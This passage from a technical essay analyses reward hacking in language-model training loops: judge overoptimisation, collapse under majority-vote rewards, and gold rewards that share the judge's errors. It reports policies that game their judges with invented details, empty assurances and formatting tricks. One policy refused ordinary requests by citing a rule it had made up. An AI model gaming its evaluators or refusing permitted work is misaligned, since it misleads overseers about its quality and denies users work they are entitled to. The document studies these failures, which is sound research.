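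Wang and Huang prove that unscored dimensions never get more effort under the converged allocation than under the best one, and get strictly less if both allocations put some effort into every dimension. This makes neglect an equilibrium, and *EvalSafetyGap* points out that accounts of this kind need no malicious agent. The theorem doesn't imply that training makes a model worse, because its baseline is the best allocation rather than the starting policy. For example, a starting policy that put only 0.1 into accuracy would have a total value of 1.26, so settling at 0.2 would be an improvement.

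The paper also claims that some value is always lost, but this holds only under a further condition. If clarity matters so much that both the best allocation and the agent's put all effort into it, the two are the same and nothing is lost. The model assumes a single period and one fixed set of human priorities, and the paper acknowledges that effort on a scored quality may improve an unscored one.

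A more basic objection is to counting coverage by the number of scores a judge returns. Wahi points out that a single number can rank outputs perfectly for a given task. For example, a score equal to the true total of clarity and accuracy would lead the agent to the even split. Wang and Huang would count this judge as covering one dimension, and they argue that everything outside the direction it rewards goes uncontrolled. But if that direction is true value, nothing people want lies outside it. Compressing qualities into one score therefore does damage only if the score ignores or misweights some of them.

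The fifth axiom extends the argument to models that use tools. If a tenth of tool pairs interact in a way that matters, ten tools create at least 14.5 dimensions of quality on average, and a hundred create at least 595. An evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools would cover a shrinking share of those dimensions.

If the argument is right, nearly every loop falls somewhat short of the best policy, which is why the definition of a misaligned fixed point needs the margin δ. The theorem helps in deciding where to look, because it predicts that loops will most neglect the qualities the judge does not score. It cannot separate good loops from bad ones, because it applies to both.

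### A model that agrees with its own majority

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. The model answers it several times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove that a model that starts below 50% correct moves towards 0%, while one that starts above 50% moves towards 100%. Their proof tracks the average GRPO update for a single prompt and assumes independent samples, an odd group size, and no clipping or KL penalty.

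With groups of three, a model that is 40% correct produces two wrong answers and one correct one 43.2% of the time. The majority is then wrong, so the update lowers the probability of the correct answer. Two correct answers and one wrong one occur 28.8% of the time and push the other way. The remaining 28% of groups are unanimous, which gives every answer an advantage of zero. On balance the model moves towards the wrong answer. In general, if p is the probability of a correct answer and η the learning rate,

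dp/dt = √2 · η · p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1)

The right-hand side is zero at p = 0, ½ and 1. It is negative between 0 and ½ and positive between ½ and 1, so all-wrong (p = 0) and all-correct (p = 1) are both stable. A small nudge away from either dies out, while a nudge away from ½ grows.

Replacing p with 1 − p only reverses the sign of the formula, so a model that starts 40% correct and one that starts 60% correct follow mirror-image paths.

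| | Starts 40% correct | Starts 60% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the start | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average reward once settled | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Entropy once settled | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Correct answers once settled | 0% | 100% |

The two loops have the same expected reward, entropy and KL divergence at every step. Any result based on those measurements therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and telling the loops apart requires information about which answer is correct.

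The all-wrong policy is worse than both baselines. But if the loss is disagreement with the majority, the policy is both performatively stable and performatively optimal, because it never disagrees with the majority. A fixed point can therefore be bad in two ways. It may be far from optimal by the loop's own measure, as in the construction by Miller and colleagues, or it may be optimal by a measure that leaves out what people want.

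*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority reward drives the most probable answer towards probability 1, whether or not it is correct. When there are more than two answers, the correct one can win without a majority, as long as it is the most common. For example, at 40% it would beat three wrong answers at 20% each.

A KL penalty against a fixed reference stops the collapse partway. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that, with exact optimisation and unnormalised rewards, the policy reaches its fixed point in one update and stays there. At β = 1, a model that starts 40% correct settles at about 20%, and one that starts 60% correct settles at about 80%. Both have an average reward of 0.80, so average reward still doesn't distinguish them.

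Exploration that treats all answers alike does not identify the correct one either. It preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can stop a correct minority answer from disappearing but cannot make it the majority answer. Hwang and Hwang analyse a related reward, the probability that another sample agrees, combined with a pull towards equal probabilities for all answers. With ten possible answers, the policy settles on its initial favourite if the pull is weaker than 0.1 and spreads evenly if it is stronger than 0.278. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

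Real models also share parameters across prompts, so training on other prompts can correct some wrong majorities. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) finds that a prompt's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output at practical batch sizes. Correct majorities on other prompts can therefore outweigh a wrong one, unless the errors share a direction, as with a widespread misconception. Larger batches do not remove such shared errors. In an extreme case, reported in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model earned full reward by answering 0 to unrelated science questions.

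### Hard cases for the definition

**The score rises while quality stays level.** Suppose training in the invented case adds a polished closing sentence to every answer, which raises the average score from 0.58 to 0.70 and leaves true value at 0.51. The policy is no worse than before, but if training with an accurate judge would have raised true value to 0.65, the fixed point is still misaligned, because training added decoration instead of improving the answers. If true value could not have risen above 0.51, the same decoration would still be reward hacking, but the fixed point would not be misaligned. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in true quality. That share measures reward hacking, and judging whether the fixed point is misaligned also requires an estimate of the true quality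 that training could have reached.

Empty gains can be enormous if the judge's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not rare enough to keep their influence small. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million answers, and the judge mistakenly scores it 10,000. A policy that gives this response once in a thousand answers gains 10 points on average at a KL divergence of only 0.006, while 99.9% of its answers can stay as they were. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that a bounded reward prevents this failure, so a judge that marks from 0 to 100 can't inflate scores without limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more than KL does.

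**The average can improve while one group gets worse.** Suppose a model trained with the majority reward starts out 90% correct on 70% of prompts and 20% correct on the rest. If the model converges on its majority answer to each prompt, accuracy rises to 100% on the larger set and falls to 0% on the smaller, and the average goes from 69% to 70%. If the smaller set consists of questions in one language, its speakers have lost the few correct answers they had. The definition should apply to each important group as well as to the average. Developers should name those groups in advance, because a search through enough small subsets will find one that got worse by chance.

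**People disagree about quality.** Wang and colleagues observe in their survey that RLHF combines diverse human values into a single score. If 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, a policy that is always brief may be the best policy or a poor one, depending on how much weight the minority gets. Measurement can't determine that weight. Some verdicts don't depend on it. If both groups would prefer a correct answer to a confidently stated fabrication, a loop that settles on fabrications is misaligned however the groups are weighted. Where the verdict does depend on the weights, developers should report the disagreement and say which weights they used.

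**The loop changes what its users want.** Perdomo and colleagues give recommendations that shape preferences as an example of predictions that alter their target. Users of a very confident model may come to expect confidence and rate careful answers lower than they once did. A new round of ratings would then favour the settled policy, partly because the policy has changed the raters' preferences. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and cannot tell whether those ideas would hold up elsewhere.

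One response is to apply the definition twice, once using the users' earlier wishes and once using their present ones. If the results are the same, the change in taste does not matter. If the policy looks good only by present wishes, it remains unclear whether it is misaligned, since people can change their minds for good reasons. For example, a student may learn to value a tutor who withholds the answer. Ratings from similar people who have not used the model would help show how much of the approval comes from exposure to it, but they would not settle whose standard should count.

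## The gap between the training reward and a held-out gold reward

Whichever standard of quality developers adopt, they need a measure of it that isn't used in training. A few hundred questions with known answers would distinguish the two majority-vote loops in the previous section, which were indistinguishable by reward, entropy and KL divergence.

The test compares the judge's score with a gold reward throughout training. If the judge's score rises while the gold reward falls, the loop has clearly gone wrong. The result is harder to interpret when the gold reward levels off or rises less than it could have.

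### Taking the measurement

Developers first set aside prompts that they won't use for training or for choosing a checkpoint. At each measurement, the policy answers these same prompts with the same sampling settings, because the settings can affect the score more than the training does. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a trained 14-billion-parameter model that beat its baseline by 16.7 points when it always chose the most probable next token, but trailed it by 23.6 points with its thinking mode on.

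The judge and the gold reward then score every answer. The judge's reading should leave out the KL penalty, which belongs to the training objective and not to the judge's opinion of the answer. The two scores usually have different units, so each needs rescaling:

z(y) = (r(y) − m) / s

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that scorer's ratings on a fixed reference set of answers. A z of 1 means the answer scored one standard deviation above the reference average. In their rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues used the pooled answers of three starting policies as the reference set. During runs of 600 steps, the policies in training answered 500 held-out prompts every 10 steps. Setting such a schedule in advance stops developers from picking a flattering checkpoint afterwards.

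Each result also needs an interval, because 500 prompts are only a sample. One way to get it is a *bootstrap*, which involves drawing 500 prompts at random from the set, allowing repeats, recalculating the result, and repeating this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each prompt's readings should stay together, because the result compares answers to the same prompt at different times. If the change in gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the interval for the average change over 500 prompts is about ±0.09, so a smaller fall could easily go unnoticed.

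A confidence interval computed over prompts does not capture variation between training runs. To measure that variation, developers need several runs with different seeds, although any errors in the judge will affect all of them.

### The raw gap and the capture index

The *raw gap* is the judge's rescaled score minus the rescaled gold reward, z_p − z_g. It tends to grow with the amount of optimisation, so a large gap may only mean that a loop has trained for a long time. The *capture index* of Wang and colleagues corrects for this by comparing the two gains over the same stretch of training:

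capture index = 1 − Δz_g / Δz_p

An index of 0 means the gold reward rose as much as the judge's score, and an index of 1 means it did not rise at all. An index above 1 means the gold reward fell, and a negative index means it rose more than the judge's score.

In the invented case, the untrained model's answers can serve as the reference set. Their judge scores have mean 0.58 and standard deviation 0.117, and their true values have mean 0.505 and standard deviation 0.204. Training at β = 0.3 raises the average judge score by 0.475 standard deviations and the average true value by 0.094 standard deviations, so the capture index is 1 − 0.094/0.475 = 0.80.

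| Settled loop | Change in judge score | Change in true value | Raw gap | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | +0.47 | +0.09 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.1 | +1.67 | −0.46 | 2.1 | 1.27 |
| β = 0.05 | +2.56 | −1.64 | 4.2 | 1.64 |

In the top row, true value did go up, but four-fifths of the gain in score has no matching gain in quality.

The index depends on the scale. In the original units, the same loop would have an index of 0.65, because true values vary more than judge scores do. Indices below 1 are therefore comparable only between loops that share a reference set. Rescaling cannot move an index across 1, because which side it falls on depends only on whether the gold reward rose or fell.

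Small gains make the index unstable. If the judge's score has risen by 0.05 and the gold reward by 0.04, the index is 0.2, but an error of 0.03 in the gold reading could put it anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If the gains were 1.0 and 0.8, the same error would put it between 0.17 and 0.23. Wang and colleagues compute the index only when the judge's score has risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations.

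### Falls from the peak and co-saturation

The capture index compares two points in training, so it can miss a rise and fall between them. With the reference resets described earlier, the true value of the invented loop at β = 0.3 would fall 1.7 standard deviations from its peak by the sixth round.

In a real run, subtracting the final reading from the highest one exaggerates that fall, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually above the true value. In simulations with no fall at all, Wang and colleagues found that the unsmoothed peak gave an average fall of 0.09 standard deviations. They therefore average each reading with its neighbours, take the highest of these averages, and subtract the mean of the last three readings. This reduced the false fall to 0.02.

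*Co-saturation* means that two curves level off together. To test for it, Ghosh and colleagues express each curve as the share of its total change that has happened so far:

u(t) = (R(t) − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀)

where R₀ is the starting value and R∞ is the plateau, both estimated by fitting a curve. They plot progress on held-out problems against progress on training problems. The points follow the diagonal if the curves keep pace and drop below it if held-out progress lags. They also divide the rate at which the held-out curve approaches its plateau by the rate for the training curve. In their cleanest run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of sixteen answers, this ratio stayed near 1 for the middle 80% of training. A ratio near 0 means that held-out progress has stalled while the training reward is still rising.

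Co-saturation is a poor guide to a loop that has already settled. The training rate approaches zero near the plateau, so the ratio has a tiny denominator and can spike without a meaningful cause. The rescaling also removes the height of each curve. If the judge's score rises from 0.58 to 0.77 while true value falls from 0.51 to 0.41 at the same pace, both curves have completed the same fraction of their change at every moment, and the points lie exactly on the diagonal. Ghosh and colleagues used the method differently, applying one exact check to both training and held-out problems. Anyone who applies it to a learned judge and a gold reward should also check the gold curve's final value.

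### The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a gold reward changes as optimisation against a learned judge continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters to provide the gold reward and to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels and optimised a policy against each judge. They could then use the gold model to score as many of the policy's answers as they liked.

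They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers and the judge picks one, with no training of the policy. In both cases the gold reward first rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

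where R is the gain in gold reward, and a and b are constants that depend on the judge and the method. (The paper calls them α and β.)

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. Under best-of-n, this is at d = a/2b, and the reward returns to its starting level at d = a/b, twice as far out. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the reward returns to its starting level at about 2.72 times that distance. KL divergence is the square of d, so if the gold reward peaked at a divergence of 10, it would return to its starting level at 40 under best-of-n and at about 74 under reinforcement learning.

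Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the judge's score.

In their experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty made the gold reward settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds, a loop with a KL penalty can converge before the gold reward peaks, near the peak or well past it, and the training reward curve will be flat in every case.

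Developers can't tell from KL divergence which side of the peak a loop is on unless they have already measured the curve for that judge and training method. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score, so the safe amount of divergence differs between the two methods. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was about the same.

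Later work has extended the pattern to direct alignment methods, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

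Gao and colleagues also analyse a case in which the gold reward never falls. Suppose the judge's score equals true quality plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for luck:

gain in quality = gain in score · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in score reflects a real gain in quality, however far the optimisation goes. If score and quality are both standardised, the fraction is the correlation between them, here 0.71, so the capture index would be 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

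A positive capture index doesn't show that a fixed point is bad, because a noisy but unbiased judge also produces one. But such noise would keep the index constant throughout training. If the index keeps climbing, the policy is probably finding errors it can exploit systematically.

### Runs in which the gold reward collapsed

The clearest recent examples come from loops in which a model supplies its own reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model to agree with the majority of its own 32 answers to each question. When they trained on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems at first rose about as fast as in a run that used the correct answers. It peaked at about twice the starting level after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed.

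The self-assigned reward jumped and the KL divergence rose sharply as accuracy collapsed. By the end, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question, so its answers still agreed with one another.

On two other training sets, the same method matched the best results of training on correct answers, but longer training on one of them, the MATH dataset, also ended in collapse. The apparent success therefore depended partly on when the run stopped. Shafayat and colleagues sensibly suggest using a small set of labelled problems to choose the stopping point. That set is then no longer held out, so the final measurement needs a different one.

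*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) extended the comparison to several rewards that a model can compute without labels, including majority votes and measures of its own confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended on the starting model, particularly on whether its initial confidence matched correctness, rather than on engineering choices. Developers therefore can't assume that a number of training steps that was safe for one model will be safe for the next. However, models trained on small training sets avoided collapse even when all their initial preferences were wrong.

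A judge that evaluates each answer can fail in the same way. In Rentschler and Roberts (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward is the log-probability an evaluating model assigns to "Yes" when prompted with whether a solution is correct. A four-billion-parameter model that evaluated its own solutions went from about 30% to over 90% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, staying close throughout to a model trained on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct.

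Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the true answer on a fraction of the training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when that fraction was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. These results are encouraging for anyone with few labels, but the labels were used to change the reward, so anyone using them this way still needs separate labelled prompts to check where the loop has settled.

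The gap can also appear when the reward is a formula. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward gave credit for overlap with the correct answer and for wording supported by the retrieved passages, and subtracted penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. At step 500, the model's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the reference about 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000 this had fallen to about 19.9%, even though the training reward had risen to a healthy-looking 0.50. About 88% of the model's wording was supported by the retrieved passages.

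Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but the accompanying table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. Training broke down outright at step 1,302. Verma suspected that long answers were being cut off and doubled the maximum length, but training broke down again at step 1,416. The better explanation is that the model could earn credit for good search habits without answering correctly. Verma reports that the hacking stopped once this credit required a correct answer.

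These are one practitioner's approximate figures, and sampling noise could explain some of the drop. If each accuracy figure came from 200 separate questions, the drop of 6.9 points would be 1.6 standard errors. With 500 questions, it would be 2.6. Reusing the same questions at both steps would usually make the comparison more precise. Verma found elsewhere that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500 samples.

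### Runs in which it stayed flat

A loop can learn to exploit its judge without the gold reward collapsing. The rent-seeking study by Wang and colleagues is the best evidence of this because it measured both rewards throughout training. They trained Qwen and Llama models with one to two billion parameters against judges built from the same two families. The gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models. Language models from another family agreed with it on about 86% of the pairs used for checking, though agreement among models doesn't rule out shared errors, as the next section explains.

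They trained each of the four combinations of policy and judge with three seeds and a KL penalty of 0.005. The judge's score rose steadily in all of them, and the gold reward rose too before levelling off. By step 600, the average capture indices were:

| Policy | Qwen judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Llama | 0.61 | 0.66 |

In one Qwen run, the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the judge's score kept rising, so nearly all of the gain in score after the peak had no matching gain in gold reward. Because the index averages over the whole run, it makes the later stages look better than they were. Developers can see this by calculating a separate index for the last part of training, as long as the judge's score rose enough in that period.

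The judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward, so under the noise formula, pure noise would produce an index of about 0.29 throughout. An index that climbs from 0.07 to 0.39 doesn't fit that pattern. The estimate is rough because the correlation may differ among answers to the same prompt.

In all the main runs, the gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far a policy can drift. In an exploratory run with the penalty at 0.001, the gold reward fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 at 0.01 and 0.05. Better judges also helped. When the judge chose the best of 64 answers, the capture index averaged 0.42 for judges trained on 5,000 pairs and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

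A policy whose gold reward has levelled off can still be well short of what it could have reached. Wang and colleagues also trained the Qwen policy directly on the gold reward. It finished 2.24 standard deviations above the reference average, compared with 1.67 for the policy trained on the ordinary judge. Because this measure favours the policy trained on the gold reward, two separate language models also compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model. The policy trained on the gold reward won 76% of its comparisons, and the policy trained on the ordinary judge won 67%. By the definition in the previous section, the ordinary loop looks misaligned if a difference of that size matters, even though its gold reward had risen a long way and barely fallen.

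The average also hid changes in behaviour. Depending on the judge, the policies learned to invent details or avoid answering.

### What the shape of the gold curve implies

At a misaligned fixed point, the gold reward may have fallen, levelled off or risen too little. A large, repeatable fall below the starting level is strong evidence of misalignment, because it shows directly that the policy is worse than the untrained model by that measure. A fall from the peak to a level still above the start is weaker evidence. It shows that an earlier policy was better, but the loss may be too small to matter.

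The absence of a fall is much less informative. Suppose 40% of misaligned loops and 5% of good loops show a clear fall. Seeing one would raise the estimated probability of misalignment from 30% to 77%, but seeing none would lower it only to 21%. With few held-out prompts, seeing none should lower the estimate even less, because the test would miss many real falls.

How to interpret a flat gold reward depends on the judge's score. If both have levelled off, the policy may have reached the best behaviour available, or the penalty may have stopped it early. If the judge's score is still climbing, the loop has not settled, and the policy is being rewarded for something that does not raise the gold reward. That may be harmless decoration, or a habit that becomes damaging with further training.

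A rising gold reward suggests that training is improving the model, but not that the model will settle near the best behaviour it could reach. The invented loop at β = 0.3 improved and still settled well short of that. A low capture index has the same limitation. If a loop stops exploring early, its gains may be small but entirely real, so its index is near zero even though it never reaches much better answers. To detect this, developers need a comparison such as the run that Wang and colleagues trained on the gold reward. They may be able to run one only for a small model or a subset of prompts.

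### Comparing rounds when the judge changes

Retraining the judge breaks the comparison between rounds. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer y₀ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₀)))

A judge's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so two equally accurate judges can give the same answer very different scores. Retraining a judge may also change how it ranks answers, which is usually the purpose.

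Suppose the example loop has settled at β = 0.1, and its developers retrain the judge on new comparisons. The new judge scores a correct answer 0.75, an invention 0.30 and a deflection 0.45. The developers then train the starting model again, using this judge and the same penalty. The new policy settles at giving correct answers 90% of the time, and true value rises from 0.41 to 0.76. But the average judge score drops from 0.77 in the old round to 0.72 in the new one, so a chart joining the two rounds would show reward falling even though the policy improved.

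When the new judge rescores the old policy's answers, they average 0.50, down from 0.77 under the old judge. The answers are the same, so this drop comes entirely from the change of judge. The new policy's answers average 0.72 under the new judge, so the rise from 0.50 comes from the change of policy.

Developers can build this into the loop by keeping a frozen set of answers and having every new judge score it. The mean and standard deviation of each judge's scores on the set are the m and s in the rescaling formula. The set should include answers from the starting model, answers from earlier rounds, and examples of known tricks. In the hypothetical case, only 5% of the starting model's answers are inventions, so a small set drawn from that model alone might barely show the most important change in the judge. Rescaling puts the scores in common units but doesn't make the judges agree, so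 comparisons between policies should still use one judge at a time.

The gold reward has to stay fixed as well. If developers replace the gold model or recruit new raters, they need to rescore a frozen set with the new measure before comparing rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a fixed gold reward to study this kind of loop over four rounds. A seven-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters and labelled new answers from the current policy in each round. They trained a much smaller judge on those labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the judge for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight seeds.

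Retraining generally brought the judges closer to the gold reward with each round and reduced overoptimisation. It worked best when each new judge trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far, instead of only the latest. But for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and every design still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after four.

The starting policy for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original supervised model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried over training from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even though the later judges were better. A developer who sees the gains level off across rounds therefore still needs the gold reward to find out how good the final policy is.

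## When the gold reward is wrong too

Comparing the judge's score with a gold reward works only if the gold reward scores answers correctly. Suppose the gold reward in the invented case gives correct answers and deflections their true value but scores an invention 0.85 instead of 0.1. It then scores 95% of the untrained model's answers correctly. Training at β = 0.1 raises the share of inventions to 49%, so this gold reward rises from 0.54 to 0.78 while true value falls from 0.51 to 0.41. The capture index is 1.27 with the true values but 0.27 with this gold reward, about what an unbiased but noisy judge would produce.

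### Requirements for a gold reward

A gold reward should not be used in training, either to score the policy's answers or to label the data the judge learns from. A judge trained on the gold reward's labels can learn its mistakes along with its standards. Gao and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in the rent-seeking study, deliberately used the gold reward to label the judges' training pairs and treated it as true by definition. That is a sensible way to study how a judge departs from the gold reward, but a developer who wants to know whether users are better off can't assume the gold reward is right.

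The gold reward should also not be used to choose the checkpoint. Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the result, as with the peaks in the previous section. It also favours checkpoints whose answers the gold reward happens to score too highly, which is a mild form of training on the gold reward.

Finally, the gold reward should differ from the judge in data, model family and method. Two reward models fitted to the same preference labels can learn the same mistakes, and two models with the same pretraining may miss the same errors. A difference in method probably matters most, because a program that looks for a reference answer and a language model that reads the whole response tend to go wrong on different responses. A gold reward that meets all these conditions can still be inaccurate, so developers need to check it on the settled policy's answers, which may be very different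 from the ones they first tested it on.

### What agreement between the two scores implies

When the judge's score and the gold reward rise together, it is tempting to conclude that the loop is aligned. The inference has four premises:

1. Both scores rose on held-out prompts by more than sampling error.
2. The judge and the gold reward do not overrate the same answers.
3. The gold reward covers everything people want from the answers.
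4. The policy could not have improved much further.

If the proxy and gold rewards share an error or leave out the same quality, their scores cannot reveal it, so checking for either problem requires other evidence.

Agreement between the gold reward and the judge is much weaker evidence of a good loop when the two share errors. Suppose a developer starts with a 30% estimate of misalignment, and the gold reward rises in 90% of good loops. If its errors are unrelated to the judge's, suppose it rises in 30% of misaligned loops. Seeing it rise then lowers the estimate to 12.5%. If the gold reward shares the error that training exploits, it may rise in 90% of misaligned loops too, and the estimate stays at 30%. A developer who thinks these two cases equally likely should estimate about 22%.

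### When the judge and the gold reward share an error

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a held-out test that failed because the training judge also graded it. Su trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, with GPT-4o rewarding answers it judged to match a reference. Su tracked progress on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions the model never trained on, but GPT-4o graded those answers too. The held-out score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more.

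Su then checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 47 answers correct, but only 10 of the 150 passed this check, compared with 12 for the untrained model. (The 31% that GPT-4o marked correct is far below the 95% in the training log. Su uses the sample as the cleaner measurement but does not explain the difference.) The model had learned to add headings, bullet points and sections of made-up context, and GPT-4o was more likely to accept wrong answers in that form.

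Grading the same answers five times gave nearly the same scores, with a standard deviation of about one point, so the error was a consistent bias that averaging would not remove. The bias also affected models that had not learned to exploit it. When Su had GPT-4o add structure to other models' answers without changing their content, the scores rose by 7 to 13 points. A shared bias can cause this failure but does not always do so. Only one of Su's sixteen runs showed the sudden jump, and a larger Qwen model trained on the same questions with the same judge did not.

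A stronger gold judge from another model family can still give a misleading result, as it did in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in text before giving a verdict. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and its scores provided about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

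Some of these judges learned to give a score directly, while others, the *reasoning judges*, learned to write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues trained three policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). The gold judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

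Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top mark of 9 from their judge, but their gold scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak. KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent the fall. With the four- and eight-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score rose along with the judge's score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. These loops had succeeded by the tests in the previous section.

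The researchers then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the smaller of these two judges. The policy was refusing ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, by citing a rule it had made up, and then adding text that approved of the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high marks, even though it was instructed to mark down answers crafted to win a high score. It still missed the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

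The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge. The judge, GPT-4.1, compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6% against a Gemini 2.0 Flash baseline, above the scores listed for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. On difficult technical prompts with a stronger baseline, it scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Its answers restated the request with extra requirements that the answers met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own.

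Most developers would count a benchmark with its own prompts, judge and format as independent evidence. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two models may not be fully independent of each other. Results from Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, would have helped settle this. The two Qwen policies did not reach the same level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences in the starting models.

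Testing the judges before policy training would not have predicted which loops ended with a high gold score. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Judge in training | Agreement with gold judge | Final gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
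| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning first | 89.3 | High |

The judges in the last two rows were both trained on the gold judge's own reasoning. A plausible explanation is that they copied the gold judge so closely that whatever fooled them fooled it too. It may also matter that a judge that reasons at length is harder to fool with crude tricks, so the policy would have to find subtler ones. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning did lead to worse gold scores on average. Either way, there is a clear reason to keep the gold reward out of the judge's training, because the gold judge is less able to reveal the mistakes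 of a judge that closely copies it.

In both studies, the misleading score rose suddenly after hundreds of steps with little change. Real learning can look like this too, but a jump in the gold reward is still as good a reason to read the model's answers as a fall would be.

### When the gold reward leaves something out

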